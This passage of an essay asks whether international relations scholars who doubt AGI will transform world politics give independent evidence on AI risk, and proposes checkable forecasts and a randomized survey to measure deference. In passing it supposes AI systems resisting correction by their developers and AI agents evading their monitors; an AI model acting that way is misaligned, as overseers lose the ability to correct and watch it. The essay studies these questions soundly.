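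Fearon, Weisiger and Dumbacher, the security scholars who doubt that AGI would transform world politics, all rely on nuclear retaliation and on the difficulty of turning clever ideas into military results. Perry World House commissioned or published all three papers in the autumn of 2025, and Dumbacher cites Fearon. If the theory of nuclear deterrence fails for AGI in some way that nobody has noticed, all three will be wrong. A reader should therefore take much less reassurance from the third paper than from the first.

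Their evidence is independent in that it did not come from AI researchers. The same is true of much of the evidence in AI Frontiers, such as the rule that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. But these authors dispute other claims, about whether AGI would overturn deterrence or whether leaders would let a machine start a war. On whether a capable system would resist correction, the discipline's sceptics have offered no more independent evidence than those who believe it would.

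### What would show independence?

The best sign of independence would be scholars changing their minds because of evidence from their own field. Kenneth Payne, a sceptic in 2018, is a partial example. Payne began to take machines more seriously after language models appeared, then tested the models in simulated nuclear crises. A reader of the earlier work could not have predicted the results, but they don't show whether a model would resist its own developers.

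Suppose a specialist in military disobedience thinks misalignment is far-fetched, then compares records of AI agents evading their monitors with records of soldiers evading their officers and finds that the same conditions predict both. If the specialist then came to think misalignment was likely, that change of mind would be new evidence. A specialist who was persuaded by reading Bostrom would provide less new evidence, because AI researchers have already weighed his arguments.

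Scholars' agreement would also be stronger evidence if they accepted some of the AI researchers' claims and rejected others. Fearon has already dismissed two of the five problems on RAND's list as grounds for an arms race. If he studied the problem of AI as an independent actor and concluded that it was serious, his opinion would count for more than that of someone who had accepted all five from the start.

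Goldman thought a track record might be the best guide for outsiders. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. International relations scholars could make similarly checkable forecasts about AI, such as the chance that China or the United States will admit foreign inspectors to a data centre by 2030, or that a laboratory will weaken its safety policy within three months of a rival's release. Accurate forecasts would give outsiders reason to trust these scholars on racing and coordination, but not on whether AI systems will be misaligned.

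A survey could measure copying directly. It would ask many scholars how likely each of the four claims is to be true. Before answering, a randomly chosen half would read that AI researchers rate the danger as high, and the other half would read that they rate it as low. Suppose the first group then put the chance of misalignment at 30% and the second at 10%, while both gave nearly the same answers about racing and arms control. The scholars would be deferring to AI researchers on misalignment and using their own judgement on the other two questions.
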